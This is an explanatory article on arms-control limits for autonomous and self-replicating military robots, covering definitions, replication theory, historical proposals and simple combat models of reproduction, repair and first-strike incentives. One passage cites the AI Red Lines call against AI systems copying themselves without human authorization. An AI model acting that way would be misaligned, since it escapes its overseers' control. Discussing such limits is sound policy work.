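# Limits on Self-Replicating and Autonomous Military Robots: Controls on Production, Reproduction and Repair

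## Which robots are meant, and what would be limited?

Limits on self-replicating and autonomous military robots are arms-control ideas for weapons that can fight without a person choosing each target. One idea is an agreed cap on how many such robots a state may hold before a war. Another is a ban on robots that build copies of themselves. Others would restrict the building and repair of robots once fighting has begun. A state could accept any of these limits without the others.

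Suppose a state holds 1,000 armed ground robots: tracked vehicles the size of a small car, each with a machine gun, cameras and a computer. Before the war the state declares them, and foreign inspectors count them. In the first month of fighting the enemy knocks out 400. Recovery crews drag many of the wrecks to workshops behind the front, where mechanics return 200 to service. A factory at home delivers 100 new robots. At a forward depot, robots of the same model unpack crates of parts and put together another 50, with no person taking part. The month ends with 950 robots in the field, fewer than the inspectors counted. Yet 1,150 different machines have served, and 200 of them have gone back into service after a knockout. (The numbers are invented.)

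The factory's 100 robots count as production, which means making robots in factories or workshops that people run. The 50 from the depot count as reproduction, or self-replication, in which robots make working copies of themselves without people. The other 200 came back through field repair, which means returning a damaged robot to use in or near the combat zone, whether people or machines do the work.

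The definitions of production, reproduction and repair leave some cases unclear. Mechanics who join the hull of one wreck to the gun and sensors of another have repaired a robot. If they keep only the hull and fit a new engine, gun and computer, they have done most of what a factory does, and a state that wanted to hide production could call it repair. A rule would need some way to determine whether a robot is still the same one, such as a serial number on the hull. A factory with nobody on the assembly line is still engaged in production as long as people run the factory. If it also built more factories without human involvement, the whole system would reproduce, even though no single robot in it did.

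### When a weapon counts as autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Diplomats call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Campaigners use a similar definition. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. As a result, the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, according to the news outlet Anews.

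If a soldier watches the camera picture from one of the 1,000 robots and fires its gun by radio, the robot is remotely operated. A drone is also remotely operated if its pilot chooses the target and decides to attack, even if the pilot is far away and the drone navigates automatically. According to an analysis in the online forum Just Security, calling a machine autonomous means little until one names the task. For example, a machine may follow a route by itself while a person chooses the destination. The analysis compares a land mine with a toaster. Both use simple switches and work without a human once set, but only the land mine can kill. Finding its own way home after losing its radio link therefore does not by itself make a robot an autonomous weapon.

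An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence or the shape of a robot. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the news agency AFP that autonomy can go into any weapon, including a missile or a bomb. HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* reports his examples. Two old ones are antipersonnel mines and warship defenses against incoming missiles, which sailors oversee without approving each shot. Gisel worries more about loitering munitions, which can search for an enemy radar and dive onto it. Such a munition destroys itself in the attack, so a rule on repair would have little effect on it, but a cap or a limit on production would. Repair rules matter for machines that survive to fight again, like the ground robots in the example.

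A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another during a mission. It may move autonomously while a person still approves every attack, and it need not be able to build anything.

How many of the 1,000 robots a cap would cover depends on the treaty's definition of an autonomous weapon, and states have not agreed on a legal definition. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, including systems that an operator supervises and can override. As Sari (2026) notes, the directive defines an operator as a person, so any task it reserves for operators must be done by a human. France has used a much narrower definition, which covers only systems able to change their own rules of operation, particularly by choosing targets outside a set framework. If the robots choose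 targets from a fixed list of vehicle types and an overseer can call them off, all 1,000 count under the American definition and arguably none do under the French one.

States have moved closer to agreement on how to characterize lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) within the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS has spent years on a common text. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from that December, characterized a LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Such a weapon is still a LAWS if a human sets the parameters of the target. In September 2026 the 128 member states agreed on a final document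 with a revised characterization. The document is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and the director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots complained that states had diluted the text in the last hours.

That wording is a shared description that states may use as a starting point. It is not a binding definition, which matters to anyone who wants to use it to count robots. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the session of 4 September, the group's chair calls it a "working characterization" and says it depends on what a system can do. The group considered but did not adopt proposals based on the purpose of the design or the system's primary function. Türkiye stated for the record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and as not prejudging future understandings.

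A capability test would count a robot toward the cap if its software could choose targets itself, even if soldiers always drove it by radio. Owners therefore could not avoid the cap by switching the function off on the day of the count. But the count would depend on software that inspectors cannot see from outside. The test might also cover old ship defenses, unless the treaty limited the cap to a narrower type, such as mobile armed ground robots above a certain weight.

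"Meaningful human control", a related phrase that recurs in these debates, refers to a disputed standard that people must keep enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force. A robot army that fully met this standard could still be very large, repair itself and grow.

### How a machine could copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine reproduction in the 1940s. According to *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), he imagined a factory in a room full of parts that uses up those parts to assemble a copy of itself. He wanted a definition that excluded cases such as a growing crystal, which also makes more of itself, so he required the factory to contain a universal constructor. This machine reads instructions, turns them into assembly steps, and can build any machine in the factory, including itself, if the parts are available.

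The copy also needs the instructions, or it won't be able to reproduce. If the instructions had to describe everything in the machine, they would have to describe themselves, and that description would need its own description, without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the same instructions in two ways. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes his design as having a constructor A, a duplicator B, a controller C, and a blueprint Φ(A+B+C), which describes the three machines but not itself. One cycle runs as follows.

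1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the blueprint and builds a new A, B and C from the available material.
2. The controller starts the duplicator, which copies the blueprint without carrying it out.
3. The controller puts the copied blueprint into the new machine and sets it going.

In symbols, the constructor turns a blueprint of any product X into that product, A + Φ(X) → X, and the duplicator turns one blueprint into two. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* shows that if X is the whole machine, A + B + C, the machine builds a copy of itself. The new machine can repeat the cycle, so a population can double repeatedly. The time each doubling takes is the population's doubling time.

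Under this scheme, a change to a weapon's blueprint, whether made by an engineer or caused by a copying error, passes to every later copy. *Modelling Early Transitions* observes that replication may be a crucial but infrequent part of what a self-replicating machine does. A robot could patrol for months and copy itself once, so watching it for a week would be a poor test of whether it can replicate. A robot that only sends its program to another robot has not reproduced in the sense used here, because the number of weapons has not increased.

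A powerful onboard computer does not make a robot a replicator either. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, which can run any computation but cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication. The result concerns an artificial world, and bacteria show that real physics allows replication. Still, it means that a system's ability to compute anything does not imply that it can copy itself, and for robots, computing and building are plainly very different abilities.

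Most readers will know self-building war machines from fiction, such as Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953), in which underground factories design and build ever more deceptive killers. These stories are where the familiar images come from, but they are not evidence about what machines can do.

### Closure

Von Neumann imagined a self-replicating machine in a room stocked with parts. A battlefield has no such stock, so it matters in practice how much a replicator must get from elsewhere. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-replicating system can supply for itself.

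At the low end, robots bolt together finished modules shipped from a factory, as in the example's forward depot. Further along, they might make frames and wheels but import motors and processors. At the far end, they would start from raw material. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed machines of this last kind, "artificial living plants" that would feed on air, water, soil and sunlight. A 1980 NASA summer study designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon that would refine lunar soil, but its designers thought it might be practical to ship the microchips from Earth.

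Closure can be high in one respect and low in another. A set of about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all of its own parts, but it falls far short of closure in control because people still plan the cuts, feed in the metal and assemble the results. Copies of an armed robot also need ammunition to work as weapons, a requirement that a lunar factory never had.

A little arithmetic shows why closure matters for arms control. Let each robot have *p* parts, let *c* be the share of those parts that the robots can make, and let *S* be the stock of outside parts. The robots can then finish at most

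*S* / ((1 − *c*) × *p*)

copies. With 2,000 parts per robot and a closure of 95 percent, each copy uses 100 outside parts, and a depot that holds 10,000 of them supports 100 copies. Raise closure to 99 percent and the same depot supports 500. The formula is generous, because it treats all outside parts as interchangeable. If each robot needs one processor and the depot has 30 processors, the robots can finish 30 copies, whatever else is on the shelves.

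The effect of a ban on reproduction would depend on how it defined reproduction. If it covered any assembly of robots by robots, it would include an ordinary factory where mechanical arms help build more mechanical arms. A ban that covered only full closure, meaning reproduction without outside parts, would still allow a state to keep a depot where robots build more robots from crates of supplied parts. The drafters would have to choose a definition between these two, or else control the outside parts.

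### The limits and who would have to obey them

These proposals draw on two bodies of rules. One is arms control, in which states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold or deploy, mostly in peacetime and mostly to make war less likely or less destructive. States usually do this through caps on numbers, bans on whole types of weapons, and inspections that let each side check the other.

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight, whoever started it. The parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

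| Object of the limit | When it applies | Who is bound | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number: a cap on robots of a defined type | Before combat | The state and, through its national law, the manufacturer | The 1,000 robots that inspectors count |
| Reproduction: no copying of robots by robots | Before and during combat | The state, manufacturer and commander; a built-in rule could also constrain the machine | The 50 copies from the depot |
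| Repair, together with new production | During combat | The state and commander; the manufacturer for new deliveries | The 200 repaired and 100 new robots |

Of these limits, a cap is the most familiar form of arms control. Its persistent weakness is breakout, a rapid build-up beyond the cap before other states can respond, and robots that reproduce would be one of several means of breakout. A wartime limit on repair is more unusual because it would require a state to restrict its own recovery when it has the most reason not to. It also depends on knowing when "during combat" begins, which is not obvious where states fight without declaring war.

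The table lists the machine only as something to constrain. The GGE's 2025 draft states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A rule built into a robot's programming, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, may stop it from copying itself, but people are still responsible if the rule fails or someone deletes it.

The diplomats' December 2025 draft would have had states refrain from manufacturing or stockpiling autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully, but it set no cap on numbers. On 3 September 2026 the chair removed a paragraph that, according to the Austrian delegate in a United Nations (2026) transcript, dealt with manufacturing. This was apparently the same provision. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also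 lost its references to design and development. Even if the manufacturing duty had survived, a state whose 1,000 robots could operate lawfully would have been free to build 10,000 more.

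## Who has proposed limits on self-replicating weapons, and in what terms?

The first proposals to limit self-copying weapons concerned machines much smaller than the ground robots of the example. In the 1980s the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people would one day build an "assembler", a programmable machine of molecular size that puts products together atom by atom. With the right program, an assembler could build another assembler. The population would double until there were enough of them, and then they would switch to making goods or weapons. Nobody has built such an assembler, but most proposals to limit reproduction came out of the argument over this prospect, which became known as molecular nanotechnology.

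### Sealed laboratories and a pledge between states

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) is remembered for "grey goo", an accident in which replicators that can feed on anything organic consume life on Earth. Drexler also worried about deliberate use. As the German physicist Jürgen Altmann recounts in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Drexler thought that a state with replicators could quickly build large numbers of advanced weapons, or release the replicators themselves in a sort of germ warfare. Such a program would need no rare isotopes, unlike a nuclear program, and could start from a very small amount of material.

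Drexler's proposals were mainly for whoever led in the technology, which he hoped would be the democracies. He wanted them to delay dangerous replicators by limiting and sealing their assemblers and keeping the designs secret. In the long run, he thought they would need an "active shield" of defensive nanomachines to find and destroy dangerous replicators. He recommended treaties and cooperation with the Soviet Union, but doubted that traditional arms control, which relies on verifiable limits, would work for this technology. His plan restricted laboratories in the leading countries but did not limit any country's weapons.

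Altmann finds the idea of a shield vague and sees no reason why defensive nanomachines should beat offensive ones. The computer scientist Bill Joy, in an article published in 2000, feared that a shield able to destroy replicators might also attack the biosphere, as an immune system can attack the body it protects. By 1991 Drexler, writing with Christine Peterson, had moved closer to arms control. They wanted the democracies to develop nanotechnology together, so that each could see what the others were doing. They opposed suppressing the research because they expected some countries to carry on and the work to move into secret military programs.

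Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, treated self-replicating weapons as a problem of rivalry between states. Strategists call an arms race unstable if a side gains a real advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis unstable if a side gains one by striking first. Gubrud argued that replicators would make both unstable. In an exponential build-up, a side that starts one generation late has about half as many weapons as its rival, so a government that suspected a rival of starting could not safely wait. Opposing forces would also mingle at close range at sea and in orbit, where an attacker who struck everywhere at once would benefit from the delay before warnings could pass between the victim's weapons.

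Gubrud did not think the danger depended on nanotechnology. If artificial intelligence took over the work of people in mines, factories and planning offices, a state could expand its arsenal without waiting for labor. He pointed out that a fully automated production system is by definition potentially self-replicating, though a conventional factory would copy itself far more slowly than an assembler. His argument therefore applies to robots the size of a car as well as to molecular machines.

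He proposed that states promise not to produce weapons in large quantities or prepare the facilities that such production may require. Treaty partners could keep agreed monitoring equipment on one another's territory. He set no numerical limit, and the promise covers only weapons, so civilian assemblers could keep working. He also wanted a treaty against placing weapons in orbit and attacking satellites from the ground.

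Gubrud warned that in a serious crisis, even the threat of force could drive states out of a weak regime. The first state to leave would also be the first to start doubling its replicators. He concluded that the only lasting answer was a single international security system, to which nations would surrender some of their sovereignty. Surrendering sovereignty is a lot to ask for the sake of a limit on production, which helps explain why others looked for rules that engineers could follow without waiting for governments.

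### Rules for whoever builds the replicator

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler and others had founded in 1986 to promote molecular nanotechnology, held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, with Drexler and Peterson among the participants. The workshop produced guidelines that the institute offered as a basis for responsible development and revised repeatedly in later years. Under the first development principle in the June 2000 draft, an artificial replicator must be unable to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment, but may do so in a controlled one. Developers are responsible for meeting this requirement, with national regulation to support it.

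Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a way to comply: a "broadcast architecture", in which the machine receives its instructions from outside instead of carrying them. In von Neumann's scheme, this means leaving the constructor in the machine and keeping the blueprint elsewhere. They expect this design to make copying very unlikely outside a tightly controlled, artificial setting. They also predict that governments everywhere will regulate artificial replicators strictly. For instance, they doubt that the American drug regulator would ever approve for general use a nonbiological medical device that could multiply inside a patient.

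Such rules might well prevent an accident, but they would do much less to restrain an army. The robots at the example's forward depot arguably satisfy the Foresight principle already, because they can copy themselves only while somebody delivers crates of parts. An arms plant full of assemblers would also satisfy it if the assemblers took their instructions from a military commander.

In a 2000 paper on runaway replicators, Robert Freitas had proposed a blunter measure, an immediate international moratorium on experiments with "artificial life" in nonbiological hardware, by which he meant replicators that forage for their own materials. He exempted software simulations and biological organisms, which laboratory rules already covered. He also proposed using satellites to monitor the Earth's surface for the heat of a spreading population. The moratorium would have limited reproduction internationally,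 but it also would not have covered the forward depot, whose robots do not forage. Joy wanted to go further and give up certain lines of research altogether. He compared the verification this would require to that needed for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale.

The Foresight guidelines reject the idea of bringing molecular nanotechnology under the treaties on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They argue that if a ban were 99.99 percent effective, the remaining 0.01 percent would develop the technology and gain an economic and military advantage over everyone who complied. Altmann replies that this reasoning would rule out every arms treaty, since no inspection system catches everything. Negotiators instead weigh the risk from undetected cheating against the risk from having no limit. He adds that the countries the United States feared most were not leaders in high technology,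 and that without a treaty every capable state would pursue military replicators as soon as they seemed feasible.

The reply works for tanks, where a few hidden vehicles change little, but it is weaker for self-replicating weapons. Altmann himself notes in his book that a single exported copy would be enough to make billions, so even small-scale cheating would be unusually dangerous and "adequate" verification much harder to achieve. He still won some sympathy from the other side. A post on the Foresight website, signed Christine, quoted the book's call for preventive limits and very intense inspection rights and commented that it sounded right.

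### Altmann's criteria and his ban

Jürgen Altmann, who had worked on disarmament since 1985, treated nanotechnology as another military technology that states might limit by treaty. In the abstract of his lecture *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2004) warned that universal assemblers and self-replicating nanorobots would bring "a race in autonomous military production and pressures for pre-emptive attack".

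His book, which draws heavily on Gubrud, gives the reasons. Almost unlimited production at little cost would contradict the idea of treaties that limit the number of weapons. If a weapon can multiply in the wild, a single copy can have enormous consequences, so a government that detects one, or believes it has, may respond on a large scale. Even allies might distrust one another, because a partner with a small lead could turn it into a decisive one.

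Altmann considered a build-up of weapons within hours or days implausible while the technology was new, but conceivable once it was widely used. He also noted that weapons made from traditional materials would still need steel, aluminum and copper, which someone would have to bring to the factory. Production from whatever materials were at hand would favor small weapons made of light elements such as carbon and silicon.

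His method is preventive arms control, which means limiting a dangerous military technology before anyone deploys it. Researchers first analyze the technology, then its likely military use. They judge both against a set of criteria, and finally work out possible limits and ways to verify them. The criteria, which he took from Götz Neuneck and C. Mölling, fall into three groups. A technology becomes a candidate for limits if it would:

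- undermine arms-control treaties or the law of war, or lend itself to weapons of mass destruction;
- destabilize the military situation, set off a technological arms race, or spread to further states and groups;
- endanger people, the environment, society and its politics, or infrastructure, chiefly in peacetime.

Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, applied these criteria to armed robots of ordinary size. He expected arms races and proliferation, as he did for almost every military use of nanotechnology, but two other findings mattered more. He judged that for at least a decade no machine would be able to tell combatants from civilians or recognize a soldier who wanted to surrender. That decade has passed, so this judgment needs to be reassessed. His second finding, about stability, depends less on the date. If two robot forces are close together, each side has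 strong reasons to attack quickly, and either side might mistake an accident or a movement for the start of an attack.

He preferred a general prohibition of re-usable, armed, mobile systems without crew. He chose "without crew" over "autonomous" to include remotely controlled vehicles, which a state could deploy in large numbers and later switch to autonomous operation without inspectors noticing. The ban would apply to armed forces and begin at the development stage. It would make all 1,000 ground robots in the example illegal, including any that a soldier steers by radio.

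Because the ban would cover only "re-usable" systems, it would exempt cruise missiles and target-seeking submunitions. Altmann saw reasons to ban some cruise missiles, but he did not want to burden a new prohibition with a demand to scrap weapons that many armies already had. Robot trucks and other unarmed systems would remain legal, but their numbers would be limited because an owner could replace a mechanical arm with a gun. He argued that if societies accepted armed police robots at all, the robots should be few, have limited mobility and carry only police weapons.

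He went further for small machines, proposing to prohibit nearly all mobile artificial systems, armed or not, below a size limit set somewhere between 20 and 50 centimeters. The ban would cover both civilians and armed forces, with exceptions for surgery and, for civilians only, exploring other planets or damaged buildings and inspecting narrow pipes.

The 2005 report leaves out molecular nanotechnology, and his book discusses limits on it separately, so none of these bans depends on whether a machine can copy itself. They would prohibit a self-copying robot the size of an insect because it is small, and a self-copying armed vehicle because it is armed and has no crew. An army's unarmed, car-sized construction robot would be subject only to the numerical limit on unarmed systems, even if it could build more construction robots and, on request, guns.

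Altmann proposed fallback limits in case states refused the main ban. He wanted states to count crewless vehicles under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the 1990 agreement that capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, and to add categories for robots that its definitions missed. He also proposed that a human make every decision to aim and fire, and that states introduce no new types of nuclear-weapon carriers, such as a walking robot with a bomb. He conceded that inspectors could not verify the rule on human decisions, since an owner can easily change the software. But he noted that most of the law of war cannot be verified either, and it still serves as a standard for judging conduct afterward.

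### Regulating what does not exist

Critics could fairly ask why diplomats should spend time on machines that nobody knew how to build. The biologists who drew up safety rules for recombinant DNA in 1975 already had a working technique. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley wrote in *Scientific American* that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". Altmann answered that he knew of no refereed paper refuting the basic concept of the assembler, and that it did not obviously break any law of nature. That is a reason to study the subject but a weak reason to negotiate a treaty, because the same is true of many machines that will never exist.

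He had a better argument from the history of the Cold War. The hydrogen bomb, the long-range ballistic missile and the missile with several warheads each increased the military danger, and once they were in service the powers found it very hard to agree on reductions. Gubrud similarly argues that states can set up controls more easily while they are at peace than after an arms race has begun. He adds that they rarely do so because the only natural constituency for arms control is public fear of war, which is weakest in peacetime. States have acted early at least once, adding a protocol on blinding laser weapons to the CCW in 1995. Altmann cites it as an example of agreed restraint in new military technology.

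David Jeremiah, a retired American admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned at a 1995 Foresight conference against restrictions that would favor those who ignored them. Terrorist groups are the obvious example of who might benefit. Altmann thought such groups were unlikely to develop these weapons by themselves. They would more probably get them from the advanced countries, through exports or leaks, so a limit among those countries would also restrict the supply to everyone else.

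The spread of armed drones supports his argument about timing. In 2005, by his account, most armed forces had no armed crewless vehicles, and his ban would have required the United States to take the missiles off its Predator drones. British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave in London, describes the Predator and the larger Reaper as already in use and other states as likely to follow. He still argued for preventive limits, but acknowledged that many governments might resist the intrusive monitoring these limits would need. Today the same ban would require dozens of armed forces to give up weapons they rely on.

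Altmann did not propose a ban on very small pure-fusion nuclear weapons, although he thought them dangerous, because they were still hypothetical and meaningful limits would be hard to define. He recommended watching the science closely and designing limits as soon as such weapons began to look feasible. By the same reasoning, a detailed treaty on self-replicating robots would be premature while they remain hypothetical, but it would not be too early to agree on who should watch the research and what signs to look for.

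### Robots without nanotechnology

Later proposals concentrated on robots that engineers could already build and mostly omitted reproduction. In 2009 Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In their founding statement, they cited dangers to peace and to civilians, and the risk that robots would make states more willing to go to war. They asked governments to discuss a ban on armed autonomous robots, limits on the range and weapons of remotely operated ones, and bans on nuclear-armed robots and robotic space weapons. They did not mention machines that build other machines.

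Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, considers the worst that cheap armed drones could do. He was responding to a fictional video of 2017 in which tiny drones pick out individuals and kill them. Killing ten billion people with one $30 drone each would cost at least $300 billion even without delivery or any defenses, which he considers out of reach for terrorists and superpowers alike. For autonomous weapons to become a global catastrophic risk, he argues, four conditions would have to hold:

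1. Artificial general intelligence arrives late, compared with progress in narrower AI and in manufacturing.
2. Manufacturers can make drones very cheaply, for less than a dollar each.
3. Defenses against drones lag behind the drones.
4. Military postures around the world encourage swarms as strategic offensive weapons that can kill civilians.

Even so, Turchin thinks swarms alone are unlikely to end humanity, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilization in a new world war. Self-replication is not among his conditions, since ordinary factories would suffice if they were cheap enough. A ban on reproduction would therefore barely affect his scenario, while a limit on production or stocks would affect it directly. He also observes that a standing robot army makes mass killing easier. He opens with a mock program of three instructions that tells a machine to find a human, kill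 the human and repeat.

Self-replication has since returned to the debate, but now it refers to software that copies itself rather than machines that build other machines. In September 2025 a group of scientists and public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The organizers' examples list lethal autonomous weapons and self-replication separately. The entry on self-replication concerns AI systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorization. A program that installed itself on another server without permission would be an example.

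### Which limits the proposals cover

| Proposal | Number of robots or weapons | Reproduction | Building and repair during a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler (1986) | No limit | The leading power seals its assemblers | Not covered |
| Gubrud (1997) | No figure, but a pledge against mass production | Covered where it serves mass production of arms | No special wartime rule |
| Foresight Institute (2000 draft) | No limit | No copying in an uncontrolled environment | Not covered |
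| Freitas (2000) | No limit | Moratorium on foraging replicators | Not covered |
| Altmann (2005) | Ban on armed crewless vehicles, or else treaty ceilings | Not covered as such | Not covered |
| Robot arms control committee (2009) | Ban on armed autonomous robots | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI red lines examples (2025) | No figure, but a ban on killing without human control | Software only | Not covered |

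None of these proposals contains all three limits, and no known draft treaty or study combines them. Gubrud's pledge comes closest because it restricts both the weapons and the means of multiplying them, but it was meant to prevent a build-up before a war and has no separate rule for wartime. None of the proposals in the table would restrict repair. Their proponents feared a sudden arms race, a machine that escapes control or a weapon that kills without a human decision, and repairing damaged robots has little to do with any of those.

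## Why do reproduction and repair change the arithmetic of a war?

Repair seems harmless next to a machine that copies itself. Once fighting has begun, though, a repaired robot and a copied one both add one robot to the force. A simple model shows how the two work together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *N* be the number of robots in service. Each day *N* changes by

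*P* + *gN* − *d*(1 − *r*)*N*

- *P* is the number of new robots that factories deliver in a day.
- *g* is the reproduction rate, the average number of copies each robot makes in a day.
- *d* is the share of the force that the enemy knocks out in a day.
- *r* is the share of those losses that repair crews return to service.

In the model, repair is immediate, so a damaged robot either returns to service the same day or is permanently lost. All four values also stay constant, although a real enemy would try to change them.

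In a war without reproduction, suppose factories deliver 100 robots a day and the enemy knocks out 5 percent of the force each day. Without repair, a force of 1,000 at first loses 50 robots a day and gains 100, so it grows until it reaches 2,000, where losses equal deliveries. If mechanics repair three quarters of the robots knocked out, the permanent loss falls to 1.25 percent a day and the force settles at 8,000. Without repair, the factories would have to deliver 400 robots a day to sustain a force that large. In general, the force settles at *P* / (*d*(1 − *r*)), where *P* is the number of robots delivered each day, *d* is the fraction of the force knocked out each day, and *r* is the fraction of those robots that are repaired.

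If deliveries stop, the force halves in about 14 days without repair and in about 55 days with it. Slower repair would not change the level of 8,000, but if each repair took ten days, another 3,000 robots would be in workshops at any one time.

### When copying outruns losses

If the factories deliver nothing but the robots copy themselves, the force grows when the reproduction rate *g* is higher than the rate of unrepaired losses, *d*(1 − *r*), and shrinks when it is lower. At a reproduction rate of 3 percent a day and losses of 5 percent, a force without repair shrinks by 2 percent a day and halves in about five weeks. If it repairs three quarters of its losses, the same force grows by 1.75 percent a day and doubles in about 40 days.

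The force grows only if it repairs more than 40 percent of its losses. A limit that held repair below that share would make a growing force shrink, even with no limit on copying. The enemy could also make the force shrink by knocking out more of it each day, but if the force repairs three quarters of its losses, the enemy would have to knock out more than 12 percent a day.

This result assumes that the robots making copies are in the battle. If they stay out of range and send their copies forward, losses at the front no longer slow the copying. Repair still affects how many robots are fighting, but it no longer determines whether the total grows.

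### What a cap on the opening stock would do

Two hypothetical states each start with 1,000 robots and lose none. One adds 100 a day from its factories. The other has robots that double in number every 30 days.

| Day | 100 deliveries a day | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| 90 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 120 | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| 180 | 19,000 | 64,000 |

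The factories stay ahead until about day 106, so a short war would end before reproduction mattered.

If a treaty had cut the self-copying force to 500 robots at the start, the force would have 32,000 on day 180 instead of 64,000, but it would reach 64,000 only 30 days later. Each halving of the opening stock therefore delays growth by one doubling period but does not limit later growth. The delay would be even shorter if the cap covered only armed robots and the state kept a large stock of unarmed ones that could build them.

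The opening stock also matters less over time when factories build the robots. With 100 deliveries a day, losses of 5 percent a day and no repair, a state that starts with 1,000 robots has about 1,800 after a month, and one that starts with 4,000 has about 2,400. After two months they have about 1,950 and 2,100. A cap on the opening stock would therefore matter mainly in the first weeks, though those weeks may decide the war.

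### Lanchester's square law

The model so far treats the loss rate as fixed, but losses depend on how many enemies are shooting. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple theory of this during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the derivation. Let *A* and *B* be the sizes of two forces, and let *a* and *b* be the number of enemy units that each of their units destroys per day. Then

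d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the battle. Its sign therefore cannot change, so the side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 2,000 robots fight 1,000 of equal quality until the smaller force is destroyed, about 1,730 of the larger force survive.

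Under the law, greater numbers can offset a large advantage in quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how analysts at RAND, an American research organization, applied it to the German Me 262 jet of 1945, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51. Three times as many P-51s would have made up the difference. The analysts suspect that nine to one is about the largest advantage in quality a force can hope for against a capable opponent. A force that doubled every 30 days would triple in about seven weeks.

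Chinese military writers have drawn a similar lesson for drone swarms. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) describes a March 2026 article in the newspaper *PLA Daily* that used the square law to argue that large swarms could win by numbers, provided that costs were low, the drones were mass-produced and logistics kept units supplied with them.

The square law assumes that every unit can find and aim at the enemy and that both forces are fully engaged all the time. When guns fire blindly into an area, a force's strength rises only in proportion to its numbers. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that the basic equations also describe two isolated forces without reinforcements, and that fits to specific historical battles have been unsatisfactory. MacKay reports that more flexible versions fitted to real battles give widely varying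 exponents. One analysis of a range of battles implies an exponent of about 0.7 instead of 2, which would make numbers less important than effectiveness. The square law is best treated as a favorable case for large robot forces, and it predicts particular battles poorly.

Reinforcements help the case for a cap, because a side that sends robots into battle as they come off the production line divides its own force. Under the square law, if 1,000 robots fight ten batches of 100 equal opponents, one batch after another, they destroy all ten and have about 950 robots left. Robots in service on the first day are therefore worth much more than the same number arriving over the following weeks, unless the side receiving reinforcements can hold them back until it has enough.

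MacKay notes that one can add growth terms to the equations. If both sides copy their robots at the same rate, *aA*² − *bB*² grows in magnitude but keeps its sign. The side that was ahead at the start still wins, and the battle takes as long as it would without copying. Each side therefore has a reason to make sure it is ahead when the fighting starts.

### Why fast copying rewards the first to move

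Gubrud warns in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that no government could safely let a rival start copying first. The square law strengthens this warning, because a side one generation behind, with half as many weapons, has only a quarter of its rival's fighting strength.

The pressure to build first can then become pressure to attack first. Gubrud describes two ways this could happen. In the first, a state that knows its replicators are slower, or its resources smaller, may start in secret to gain a temporary lead. When its rivals find out, it has to attack before they catch up or lose its advantage. In the second, a power with a large existing arsenal sees a competitor catching up and attacks while it is still ahead. Altmann expected the same pressures.

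Lanchester's equations give no advantage to firing first, because both sides fire continuously from the start. The salvo equations, which Wayne Hughes developed for missile battles between warships, do give one. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* names them as the second theory that governs mass in war. Suppose ten robots face ten others. Each can fire three missiles at once and shoot down two, and every missile that gets through destroys a different robot. The side that fires first launches 30 missiles, the defenders stop 20, and the remaining ten destroy the whole force before it can fire back. If the attacker had only seven robots, it would launch 21 missiles and destroy one robot. When defenses are close to saturation, a modest lead in numbers can make a first strike decisive, provided the attacker knows where the targets are.

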